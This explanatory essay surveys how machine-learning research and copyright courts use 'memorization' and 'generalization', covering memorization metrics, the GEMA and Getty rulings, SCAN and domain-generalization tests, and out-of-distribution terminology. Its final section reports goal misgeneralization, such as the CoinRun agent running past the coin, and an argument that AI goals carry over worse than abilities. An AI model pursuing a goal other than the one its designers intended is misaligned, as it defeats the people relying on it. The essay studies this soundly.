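Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, also argue that producing a text doesn't prove memorization. A model that gives the right value for 2¹⁰⁰ may have calculated it. Their solution is to compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general patterns in the data, and measure the difference in bits:

unintended memorization ≈ log₂(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

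The value is zero if the trained model gives the text a lower probability than the reference model does. Suppose the phone number has seven digits, and the reference model gives all ten million possibilities the same probability. The trained model gives the right number a probability of 0.30, which is three million times the reference model's, so it has memorized about 21.5 bits. Both models give the list of numbers from one to one hundred a probability close to one, so the value for the list is close to zero.

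Morris and colleagues call the rest of what a model has learned about its data "generalization" or "intended memorization". This makes generalization a part of memorization instead of its opposite. They also use "unintended memorization" more broadly than Carlini and colleagues do, because their term can include details that improve predictions, such as the label of the rare bird.

"How much do language models memorize?" measured how much a model can hold by training small models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to generalize from. The amount memorized stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

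At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times as much. It can't have memorized most of that text word for word, though it may have memorized many individual passages. The estimate is rough because the largest models in the capacity experiment had only about 20 million parameters.

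When trained on real text, the models memorized until they reached their capacity, and their predictions for new text improved only after that. When the training set was very large and had no duplicates, the researchers could extract training text no more often than text the models had never seen. They attributed all the remaining extraction to generalization.

Cooper and colleagues object that the unseen text may have included near-copies of training text, and that failure with one extraction method doesn't show that other methods would fail. But they also recommend comparing training text with unseen text, and by their standard too, equal extraction rates give no evidence of memorization. Their objection is stronger against the general conclusion that extraction is unreliable evidence, because their own comparisons found clear differences for other models and texts.

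### Opposite results from the same training run

In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) compared three measures of memorization on the same strings. They trained the language model Mistral-7B on an artificial language, so they knew its rules and how often each string occurred. One measure, recollection, counts a string as memorized once the model's loss on it falls below a fixed level. Another, the counterfactual measure, counts it as memorized once the loss is lower than it would be at the same stage of training had the model not trained on that string.

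The third measure, which Ghosh and colleagues call contextual memorization, is stricter. It compares the model's loss on a string with the lowest loss the model reaches without training on that string. They illustrate this with a German speaker and an English speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker can predict much of the paragraph from knowing the language, so reciting it takes less memorization.

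They followed three strings that occurred at different frequencies. By the recollection measure, the model memorized the most frequent string first, after 6 passes through the data, and the other two after 10 and 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures reversed the order. The most frequent string had the most in common with the rest of the language, so the model could predict it well without having seen it, and training on the string itself took longer to give an advantage.

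The measures also gave different results for how much the model had memorized overall. In a language with highly unpredictable strings, at the point where the model predicted new strings best, it had memorized none of its training strings by the recollection measure and nearly all of them by the other two. Larger training sets increased memorization by the recollection measure and reduced it by the others.

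Ghosh and colleagues prefer their own measure for separating memorization from learning. But someone who wants to keep a frequently repeated password secret needs to know whether the model can recollect it, even if the model could have inferred it from other text. Most of the study's experiments used artificial languages, though the measures also gave different starting points for memorization in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali.

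### "It only memorized the answers"

Ghosh and colleagues begin their paper with Herbert Simon's remark about the difference between learning a lesson by rote and learning it with understanding. People who dismiss a benchmark score because the model "only memorized" the answers rely on the same contrast. They claim both that the training data contained the answers and that the model couldn't have found them otherwise. Contamination supports the first claim but doesn't settle the second.

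In the programming benchmark example, model P had seen solutions to 200 of the 500 problems and solved two thirds of the rest. If the 200 were no harder than the others, P could have solved about 133 of them without seeing the solutions, so "only memorized" is true of about 67. In Feldman's terms, the average memorization value for the 200 is about 0.33.

The developer can't tell from P's answers which 67 these are, because P reproduces the published solution in all 200 cases. To find out, the developer would have to train P again without those solutions. Testing P on new problems takes much less computation and would show how well it can program, but not which of the old problems it could have solved without having seen their solutions.

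## Memorization in copyright courts

Copyright gives authors control over copies of their works, so courts have had to decide whether a model that has memorized a work contains a copy of it. Two European courts ruled on the question a week apart in November 2025. A Munich court held that two of OpenAI's language models contained the lyrics of nine German songs. The High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, contained none of the photographs at issue. The two courts had different evidence and applied different laws, so the rulings conflict less than they seem to.

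### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, a society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including "Atemlos" and "Männer". The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) issued its judgment in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), roughly "unlawful reproduction through memorization of works in and by an AI language model". Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics.

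GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT short questions, such as what the lyrics or chorus of a named song were, and then asked for the first and second verses. ChatGPT answered without searching the web. Its versions differed from the originals, but the songs were clearly recognizable.

OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked these answers, partly by trying its prompts several times. To show how far a user can steer a model, OpenAI wrote a riddle with 13 tasks. One task asked for a synonym for "without breath", and another for the result of 6 times 6. Together, the answers formed two lines from each of two of the songs. The court thought the comparison helped GEMA, whose prompts were far simpler. GEMA's lawyers could write their prompts knowing only the song titles, without the knowledge of the lyrics needed to write such a riddle.

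The two sides also disagreed about the word "memorization". GEMA used it to mean that a model's parameters hold training data in a form that someone can make visible again, and used "regurgitation" for output that reproduces the data. OpenAI said that researchers use "memorization" only for a model's ability to produce text identical to its training data in response to certain inputs, which makes it the same as what GEMA called regurgitation. According to OpenAI, the parameters reflect patterns learned from the whole training set and don't store particular texts.

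The court's definition was closer to GEMA's. A model has memorized a text if its trained parameters contain the full text, not just information drawn from it. If the training data are known, a court can test for memorization by comparing them with the model's outputs for simple prompts, as long as the matching text is long enough to rule out chance.

This test doesn't quite match the definition, because an altered verse can't show that the parameters contain the whole verse. GEMA argued that they did, and that the changes, which GEMA called hallucinations, came from ChatGPT's random choice of tokens. On that account, a single answer can contain both a memorized verse and a hallucinated line. The court didn't need to accept this argument, because it held that it was enough for the models to be able to generate likely sequences of tokens that recognizably reproduced the lyrics.

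From there, the legal argument was short. German law treats as a reproduction any physical fixation of a work that can make the work perceptible to human senses, directly or with technical aids. The EU directive behind the German statute covers reproduction by any means and in any form. The court reasoned as follows:

1. The lyrics are too long and complex for the matches to be coincidence, so the models have memorized them.
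2. The lyrics therefore have a physical form in the parameters, even if only as probabilities spread across the model. An MP3 file also discards part of the original recording, and it still counts as a copy.
3. Anyone with a screen and a chatbot can make the lyrics perceptible with a simple prompt.
4. The models therefore contain reproductions of the lyrics.

GEMA didn't have to show where in the model the lyrics were. The court also declined to decide whether the model was "storing" the lyrics or "reflecting" learned patterns, because it output the lyrics either way. The parties' disagreement over wording had little effect on the result.

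OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works to analyse them automatically for patterns. The court accepted that the exception covers copies made while preparing training data, but held that it doesn't cover copies that remain in the finished model, because those serve no further analysis. The court added that if developers cannot prevent memorization, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose its earnings from them and pay damages. It also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for what ChatGPT produces in response to such simple prompts.

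### Photographs in London

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion but had dropped most of its copyright case by the end of the trial. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) records that Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and its claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the examples in evidence. The judge, Joanna Smith, therefore never decided whether any image from Stable Diffusion copied a Getty photograph.

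Getty still argued that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into the country. Under the British statute, an article made abroad can be an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty said this was true of the model's weights (its parameters) because of how Stability had made them. It expressly did not claim that Stable Diffusion was a copy of its photographs or stored copies of them.

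The judge accepted that an "article" can be intangible, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains, but held that an infringing copy must itself be a copy, and the weights did not store any of the photographs. She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt", as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

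Getty won several other points. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that the judge found evidence that Stability had trained the model on Getty's works, probably in the United States. She also held that offering the weights for download in the United Kingdom, where people downloaded them, counted as importing them. The claim still failed because the weights contained no copy of Getty's works, and Getty had never said they did.

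### Where the rulings differ

According to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, the Munich decision directly contradicts the one from London, and British law doesn't recognize model weights as infringing copies at all. That goes too far, because the judge in London wasn't asked to assess evidence like GEMA's:

| | Munich | London |
|---|---|---|
| Works | nine song lyrics | photographs |
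| Outputs | altered but recognizable lyrics | alleged copies, on which the court made no finding |
| What the claimant said about the model | it contains the lyrics | it does not store the photographs |
| Legal question | Did OpenAI reproduce the lyrics in its models? | Did Stability import or deal in an infringing copy? |
| Answer | yes | no |

The Munich court decided that a model's ability to reproduce lyrics amounts to storing them. The London judge would have had to decide the same question for pictures if Getty had shown that Stable Diffusion produces a near-exact copy of a photograph whenever someone types its title, and had argued that the weights must therefore contain the photograph. Nobody presented such a picture to the judge. The London judgment does contrast storing works with learning patterns, which might suggest that the answer would have been no.

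OpenAI had described its models much as the London judgment did, as containing learned patterns instead of stored works. The claimant in London agreed that the model stored no copies, whereas in Munich OpenAI's description was a disputed defence. The Munich court rejected it as irrelevant because the judges had seen the lyrics in the models' output.

The type of work also matters. A court can compare lyrics word by word, but a generated image almost never matches a photograph pixel for pixel, so someone has to decide how much similarity is enough. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who led some of the first studies of extraction, makes this point in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025). He also suggests that models may memorize images less often because an image contains far more data than a passage of text, but he labels this as conjecture.

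### Two appeals and a ruling on music

Neither ruling is final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the German case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The EU's highest court may also settle some of the questions in C-250/25, a Hungarian case against Google that the Munich judges mentioned, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has suggested Google could be liable if its Gemini chatbot's answers infringe copyright. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, and a ruling on Gemini's answers could also leave open whether the model itself is a copy.

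On July 31, 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA again, this time against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs from short descriptions. Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema* that Suno has to pay damages. The songs in the case again included "Atemlos", along with "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young", according to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026).

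The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in a journalists' union newsletter that draws on a law firm's summary, lists four infringements by Suno: it copied six songs for training in the United States, reproduced them in Germany through memorization in the model, made them available to the public by offering the model, and reproduced them in its outputs. The court again compared the model to MP3 and JPEG files.

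The Suno ruling also went beyond the OpenAI ruling by applying American law to the training. In the United States, fair use permits some copying without the owner's consent. The court found that no exception applied and that Suno had no lawful access to the songs, because it had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to collect them.

The Suno ruling extends the court's view of memorization from lyrics to music, but it is weak evidence that other courts will agree, because the same chamber heard both of GEMA's cases.

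### One word for a model and for its output

The Munich judges cited a law review essay by a computer scientist and a law professor. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, argue that parties, courts and scholars "talk past one another" because "memorization" is ambiguous. By their definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data if:

1. it is possible to reconstruct from the model
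2. a near-exact or exact copy
3. of a substantial portion
4. of that specific piece of training data.

They distinguish memorization from three related terms. Suppose a model has memorized a song about snow. If a user asks for the lyrics and gets them, that is extraction, because the user meant to obtain a copy. If another user asks for a new winter poem and gets the same lyrics, that is regurgitation, which covers any such output, whatever the user intended. Reconstruction is broader and includes recovering the lyrics by analysing the parameters, without generating any text. The model has memorized the song even if none of these ever happens.

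The essay starts with the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Given the opening of a Times article, GPT-4 had continued with hundreds of words from the original, changing only a few. The Times said the model had memorized its articles. OpenAI answered that the newspaper had manipulated the model with prompts that ordinary users wouldn't write.

Both statements can be true, since the first describes the model and the second describes how someone got the text out. The parties would still disagree about who is responsible for the copying. But under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, OpenAI's point about unusual prompts isn't evidence against memorization, because a model memorizes during training, before anyone prompts it.

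The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the Times by suggesting that it sue toothpick makers. He wrote that if you measure a toothpick in exactly the right way and convert the length into binary and then into English, you can read the day's lead article on it. But the article is in the measuring instructions, and suitable instructions would produce it from any toothpick. OpenAI's 13-part riddle is similar because the user supplies the lines. Nobody has reconstructed them from the model, so the first part of the definition is not met. A prompt that contains only a song's title is different, because the rest of the text must come from somewhere other than the prompt.

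The definition also excludes some copying that matters in other areas of law. Getty brought a trade mark claim over generated pictures that carried its watermark, and had limited success. A new picture with Getty's watermark copies the mark, but not a substantial portion of any particular photograph.

Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that a model that has memorized a work is a "copy" of it under American copyright law. They take no position on who should win the lawsuits. A copy can still be lawful, for example under fair use.

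### Privacy research as evidence

Much of the evidence about memorization comes from privacy research. Carlini warns that lawyers on both sides cite these papers on questions the researchers never studied. The researchers were looking for personal information, such as phone numbers and faces, while copyright protects creative expression. They tried to provoke the worst case, so their results reveal little about ordinary use. They also reported only the memorization they could confirm, so their figures are minimums.

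In one of the papers, from 2020, Carlini's team checked 1,800 candidates by hand and found that a third of them, 600, were memorized by GPT-2, an early language model. The team stopped there because 600 examples were enough to prove a risk to privacy. The figure is therefore not a total, though some people cite it as evidence that a model memorizes only 600 examples out of billions.

In a later paper, researchers tested Stable Diffusion by generating 500 images for each of 350,000 training images, or 175 million in total. A legal filing reported that only 109 of the 175 million were duplicates or near-duplicates of training images, or one in 1.6 million. Carlini considers 350,000 the correct denominator, which gives about one in 3,200.

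Even that figure isn't a rate for training images in general. The team chose images that occurred especially often in the training data, which raises the rate, and counted only very close matches, which lowers it. A search aimed at artworks, which the team didn't run, might have found more.

Getty's lawyers cited the same paper to show that Stable Diffusion sometimes regenerates training images. Carlini calls the statement accurate but of little help to Getty, since none of the images the team found were Getty's. In the introduction to its judgment, the High Court of Justice in London says that the model "does not store training data". This is too broad, since a user could type a certain woman's name and get a photograph of her from the training set. The ruling depends on a later finding in the judgment, which concerns only Getty's works and doesn't conflict with Carlini's results.

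Another filing quotes Carlini as saying that diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, are "explicitly trained to reconstruct the training set". This describes the models' objective, which in machine learning means the mathematical function that training optimizes. For these models, the function measures how well they restore training images after researchers have added noise. A lawyer may misread the sentence as saying that developers want copies. Carlini replies that no one wants that, and that the goal is very much the opposite.

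Carlini advises lawyers to collect their own evidence, and GEMA did so. LG München I cited the 2020 paper only for the general point that models can contain and reproduce training data. For the nine songs, the court relied on ChatGPT's answers.

### Is the model a copy?

If a model contains a copy of a novel, making or downloading the model may infringe copyright, even if nobody ever prompts it for the novel. If the model only enables people to produce copies, courts can deal with each copy as it appears. American courts have not yet decided whether a model that has memorized a work contains a copy of it, although more than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI are pending before them.

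In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper concede that "memorization" is an unfortunate word, since it sounds like a comparison with a student preparing for an exam. (Lemley is a law professor who has represented AI companies in some of these lawsuits, and Cooper co-wrote the essay with Grimmelmann.) But they insist that it is a technical term, meaning that a piece of training data has left a strong enough imprint on the model's weights for someone to extract it.

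Lemley and Cooper don't think this fact settles the legal question. They expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward, a result they call unsatisfying as policy. Their prediction is more cautious than the earlier essay, which treated any model that had memorized a work as a copy of it.

By this test, courts would have to consider each work separately. In a 2025 study of models that anyone can download, Cooper, Lemley and others estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce short passages at least half the time. The figure was 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta. A court could therefore find that the model contains a copy of much of the Harry Potter book but almost none of *Sandman Slim*.

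The test for whether extraction is "straightforward" also needs a limit on how many attempts a court allows, because repeated attempts can extract a text that a single attempt would probably miss.

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that memorization is relevant to copying but isn't the same thing, and isn't enough to prove infringement. It isn't necessary for infringement either. A model might memorize a list of facts, which copyright doesn't protect. Another might reuse a novel's characters and plot in entirely new words, which can infringe copyright even though a search for matching text would find nothing.

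Haviv and colleagues also doubt that extraction proves that a model contains a copy. Researchers have extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting a model with other passages from the book, so they already needed part of the text. Haviv and colleagues compare the model to an encrypted PDF that nobody has the key to. The file contains all the information in the original, but it is arguably not a copy because nobody can read it. Scientists can partly reconstruct a picture from the brain activity of a person looking at it, but few people would say that the brain contains a copy of the picture.

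These comparisons are stronger objections to some extraction studies than to the Munich ruling. GEMA's lawyers didn't supply any of the lyrics, and they used an ordinary chatbot, which is closer to opening a PDF than to breaking its encryption. If the test is whether people can retrieve the work with standard software, as Haviv and colleagues suggest, the nine songs are a strong case for calling the model a copy. Lemley and Cooper's test would probably lead to the same conclusion.

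The two papers differ more over what to examine. Haviv and colleagues recommend evaluating a model's outputs for the risk of infringement, not the contents of its weights. If a developer adds a filter that stops a chatbot from printing song lyrics, an evaluation of its outputs would find little risk, although the model has memorized as many songs as before. The filter may protect songwriters well enough if only the developer has the weights. But if the developer publishes them, anyone can run the model without the filter, and the evaluation would miss the lyrics they could obtain.

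## Generalization as success and as failure

Researchers have used "generalization" in different senses for about fifty years, though the word can seem more settled than "hallucination" or "overfitting" because almost everyone in machine learning wants models to generalize. In *The Terminology of Machine Learning*, an editorial in the journal Machine Learning, Langley (1986) found that researchers used the word in two of these senses and rarely explained which one they meant.

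Suppose two programs have to learn what a mug is from descriptions of objects. One starts with a single mug, which is red and ceramic and has a handle, and takes the whole description as its rule. When it receives a blue mug, it drops the colour from the rule. The other starts with the rule that everything is a mug. When it receives a bowl labelled "not a mug", it adds the condition that a mug must have a handle.

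In the broad sense, generalization is any method of getting a rule from examples, so both programs generalize. In the narrow sense, it means searching step by step from specific descriptions towards more general ones, which only the program that started with the red mug does. The other program works in the opposite direction, which researchers called discrimination or specialization.

Langley feared that the shared word would lead people to conclude, falsely, that every learning program must start with specific descriptions, since all learning from examples is called generalization and generalization moves from the specific to the general. The program that began with "everything is a mug" is a counterexample, but Langley suspected that many researchers worked as if the conclusion were true and overlooked methods that might have suited their problems better. The mistake was easy to make because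 most programs of the time started from one example, and turning one red mug into a rule looks like a move from the specific to the general. The difference between learning from examples and moving from the specific to the general only becomes visible with the next mug, when the program changes a rule rather than an example.

A footnote in the editorial adds a sense of "generalization" from experimental psychology. An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus generalizes if it gives the same response to a similar one, however it learned the original response. A pigeon trained to peck at a green light generalizes if it also pecks at a yellowish light, whether or not the yellowish light brings food.

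Langley wanted researchers to abandon the word "generalization", and proposed "characterization" for the broad sense and "specific-to-general" for the narrow one. The journal left the choice to its authors, who kept "generalization". *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 1,200 papers in the main archive of language-processing research mentioned it in their title or abstract within five years.

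None of the senses in the editorial requires a correct result. A program that sees one red mug and concludes that all mugs are red has still generalized, though badly. Today the word usually implies success. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) distinguish the process of forming a rule, the resulting rule, and the use of that rule on new data. Langley's two machine learning senses concern the process. Machine learning researchers now mainly ask whether a model makes accurate predictions on new data, and they disagree about what has to be new.

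### New commands and new combinations

In learning theory, generalization requires only that the examples be new. The best-known framework, probably approximately correct learning, concerns whether a model trained on a random sample will usually have a low error on further data from the same distribution. The term "generalization gap" uses this sense of generalization, which is measured on a test set from the same source as the training data.

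Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, showed how much can depend on that condition. They built a small artificial language called SCAN, in which a network has to translate commands into actions. "Jump twice" becomes two jumps, and "jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump. The language has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands. Lake and Baroni divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways and trained many versions of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time:

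| Test commands | What is new about them | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% of all commands | the exact command | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions | the length, after training on up to 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left" | the combination, after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump" | the combination, after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

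In the random split, the parts of each test command appeared many times in the training commands. One network reached about 93% accuracy after training on only 4% of the language. In the "jump" test, the training set contained "jump" by itself and every command with the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run twice". A person who knows what "run", "run twice" and "jump" mean can work out "jump twice", but the networks almost never could.

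"Turn left" was easier because the action of turning left also appeared in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", although the command itself appeared in training only on its own. The action of jumping appeared only with the bare word "jump". Adding commands that combined "jump" with other words to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands to 38.3% with eight different combinations and 88.4% with 32.

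High accuracy didn't mean that a network had learned the rule either. One network that did well on "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person who understood the longer command failing on the shorter one.

The failures are unsurprising by the standards of learning theory, because the training and test data come from different distributions. Lake and Baroni concede this but reply that the training data contained everything needed to work out the rules. If a network represented "twice" as an instruction to repeat whatever comes before it, "jump twice" would look much like "run twice", and the two sets of data would be quite similar. Whether a command comes from a new distribution therefore depends partly on how one describes it. The comparison with people is less secure, because Lake and Baroni suspected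 that people would find the "jump" test easy but didn't test any.

Other researchers doubted that the tests measured what they were meant to. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response to Lake and Baroni, argues that a network can do well on SCAN without generalizing in the strong sense they meant. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts two follow-ups. In one, Lake, Baroni and a colleague criticized their own earlier tests and tried new ones, such as combining the familiar words "jump", "around" and "right" for the first time. The networks did considerably better, but the researchers still concluded that the networks hadn't learned to combine words by rule. In the other, convolutional networks, which have a different design, also did better but made unsystematic errors. All these networks were small and trained only on SCAN, so the results are weak evidence about today's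 language models.

### New kinds of picture

In computer vision, researchers often want a classifier to work on a new domain, such as a different style of picture or a different place. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested this on seven collections of images for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). One of them, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained networks on three of these styles and tested them on the fourth, leaving out each style in turn.

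Researchers had published dozens of algorithms for this problem, many of which look for features that stay the same across the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare eight of these algorithms with ordinary training, which minimizes the error on all the training images together. When they chose settings using images from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the domains left out, and the best of the eight averaged 67.2%. On PACS, ordinary training labelled 97.8% of photographs correctly, but only 78.0% of cartoons.

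They credit the strong results of ordinary training partly to larger networks, careful tuning and randomly altered copies of the training images. These are standard ways to improve results on new images from the same distribution, so success in the learning-theory sense can go together with success on new domains, although the "jump" test shows that it doesn't have to.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also had to decide how new a domain must be. Earlier tests on rotated handwritten digits had used the same 1,000 digits at every angle, so a network was tested at a new angle on digits it had already trained on. The researchers considered this a leak of test data and gave each angle its own digits.

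A similar problem comes up in choosing a network's settings. If researchers try 20 settings on the new domain and keep the best, the domain is no longer entirely new. On a collection of coloured digits, one special algorithm was about as accurate as ordinary training (51.8% against 52.0%) when researchers chose the settings without consulting the new domain. When they could consult it, the algorithm was far more accurate (70.2% against 58.5%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report both results but don't regard the one with access as a valid benchmark.

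They also ask why anyone should expect a network trained only on photographs to classify cartoons. Someone who needed to classify cartoons would collect and label a few. (Their own networks had an easier task, because those tested on the cartoons in PACS had also trained on paintings and sketches.) If the expectation is unreasonable, 78% on cartoons may be a good result rather than a failure to generalize.

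### Same word, different tests

It would be a mistake to take the 99.8% from the random split as evidence that a network understands how commands combine. Lipton and Steinhardt warn against this kind of mistake in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They call "generalization" a suitcase word, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's term for a word that has several meanings. In the technical sense, it means generalizing from a training set to a test set. People also use it more loosely for transfer from one population to another, or from an experiment to the real world. Lipton and Steinhardt argue that confusing these meanings makes people overestimate what current systems can do.

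One of their examples is a 2017 paper that reported "dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer". The classifier had low error on test images from the same distribution as its training images, but dermatologists work in widely varying circumstances that change unpredictably. The classifier may have matched them on the test images, but that doesn't show it would match them in a clinic with different patients and cameras.

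Two meanings aren't enough to sort the tests that researchers actually run. Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers on language processing, with 619 experiments on generalization, and found no real agreement on which kinds matter. Their taxonomy, known as GenBench, classifies each experiment along five axes. The table applies it to the "jump" test and to a test that they mention, in which translation models trained on standard text had to translate noisy text from an internet platform. (The classifications are one reasonable reading.)

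| Axis | "Jump" commands | Noisy internet text |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | cognitive: does the model generalize as people do? | practical: where can people use the model? |
| Type of generalization | to new combinations | to a new domain |
| Kind of shift | the inputs change, but the right answers to them don't | the same |
| Source of the shift | researchers generated all the data | the difference occurs naturally |
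| Where the shift occurs | between training and testing | the same |

A model could pass either test and fail the other, so the claim "the model generalizes" is too vague to check until the speaker says which kind of test they mean.

The motivation for testing generalization also affects how people interpret a failure. A company that wants to translate internet comments would see a low score on them as a limit on where it can use the model. Other researchers, who test whether a model has learned the intended task at all, take a failure as proof that it hasn't and that its earlier success came from a shortcut. The company might consider a translation model good for standard text, while these researchers conclude from the same scores that it never learned to translate.

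The names for the shifts have also changed meaning. In statistics, a covariate shift is a change in the inputs that does not change the relation between inputs and right answers, as in both columns of the table. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that an influential 2015 paper by Ioffe and Szegedy used the term for any change in the distribution of a model's inputs. As a result, Google Scholar listed that paper first in a search for "covariate shift".

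### How far outside is "out of distribution"?

Researchers often call test data out of distribution (OOD) when it differs from the training data. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* (2022), Farquhar and Gal criticize this definition as ambiguous. They worry that people may believe they have made general progress on OOD data when their progress is limited to certain cases. They distinguish four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions.

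For a classifier that sorts photographs into ten kinds, such as cats, trucks and ships, the four types might be blurred copies of ordinary test photographs, photographs from another country, pictures of pianos, and random pixels. The classifier should still label a blurred truck as a truck, but it should abstain on a piano, which belongs to none of the ten kinds. A classifier that confidently labels everything could do well on the blurred trucks and fail completely on the pianos, and researchers could describe either result as its performance on OOD data.

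Data can also be OOD to different degrees. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an online essay, gives the example of a network that learns to recognize forks. A new fork of a familiar design, photographed from familiar angles, is only slightly OOD. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is much further OOD. According to the essay, most evaluations are like the first fork, while training a chatbot in the hope that it will be fit to run the world is like the second.

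With forks, someone can at least look through the training photographs. The comparison is far harder for a language model trained on much of the web. The training data may lack an exam question but contain a translation of it, a discussion of it or a hundred similar questions with solutions. If someone asks for a lentil soup recipe in the form of a sonnet, the model has certainly trained on recipes and sonnets, and possibly on recipes in verse. Searching the data for the exact request would reveal very little about whether the model had generalized. Morris and colleagues could separate memorization from generalization fairly cleanly because they trained their own small models on data they had chosen.

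Training in stages also makes good test results harder to interpret. Suppose a company takes a pretrained language model, trains it further on legal contracts and tests it on medical notes. Medical notes are a new domain relative to the contracts, but pretraining probably included plenty of medical text. A good result may show that the model applied something it learned from law to medicine, or only that it retained what it had learned about medicine in pretraining. GenBench records the stage at which a shift occurs partly for this reason, and it includes "assumed" among its options for the kind of shift.

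A dispute from late 2025 depended on what counts as new. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that "models still can't generalize". shash42 replies that models do generalize to many requests outside the training distribution, such as coding tasks, especially if the requests combine kinds of material the models have trained on. Models also respond correctly to completely new phrasings and misspellings.

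According to shash42, Sutskever probably used "new" to mean tasks that no developer has described in advance. There will always be such tasks, because everyone wants something slightly different from a model and what people want keeps changing. Once a developer can describe a kind of task, the developer can produce training data for it and raise the model's score. By this standard, a high score on a coding benchmark isn't evidence of generalization even if none of the test questions leaked, though it may be if generalization only requires handling new phrasings and new combinations.

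shash42 recommends treating generalization as a matter of degree: how far a model can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen. This fits the forks, but it requires a way to measure the distance between a task and the training data, which the post doesn't supply. Two people could agree that generalization is a spectrum and still disagree about where to put a coding task.

A reader of the post objected to its claim that the statistical sense of generalization no longer fits language models. Current models often write out long reasoning before they answer, which they don't do in the same way during training, so the classical theory doesn't apply to the answer as a whole. The reader thought the theory probably still applied to each next-token prediction. Another reader complained that managers use "generalization" to mean AI that does everything perfectly on the first attempt.

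### When a model generalizes the wrong thing

A model can also fail by generalizing too much. Ilievski and colleagues describe hallucinations as "overgeneralisation errors", in which a language model replaces specific facts with false ones. In alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, the problem can be that a model learns an unwanted goal or character trait that carries over too well to new situations.

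In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places after training, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Randomizing the coin's position in a small share of the training levels made this much less common.

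During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward, so no one could tell from the agent's score which it was learning. Suppose that in 100 test levels it reaches the end 90 times and touches the coin 40 times. Its success rate is 90% if we measure its skill at getting through levels, but 40% if we measure how often it does what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues reserve "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. An agent that fell into the first pit would have failed to generalize in a more ordinary way.

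*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, another online essay, argues that abilities will tend to carry over better than goals. A capable agent often notices when its methods aren't working and corrects them, but it has no similar reason to correct a goal that differs from the one its designers intended. The CoinRun agent illustrates the difference, though it didn't correct itself this way. During training, it lost rewards when it fell into pits but never for running to the right.

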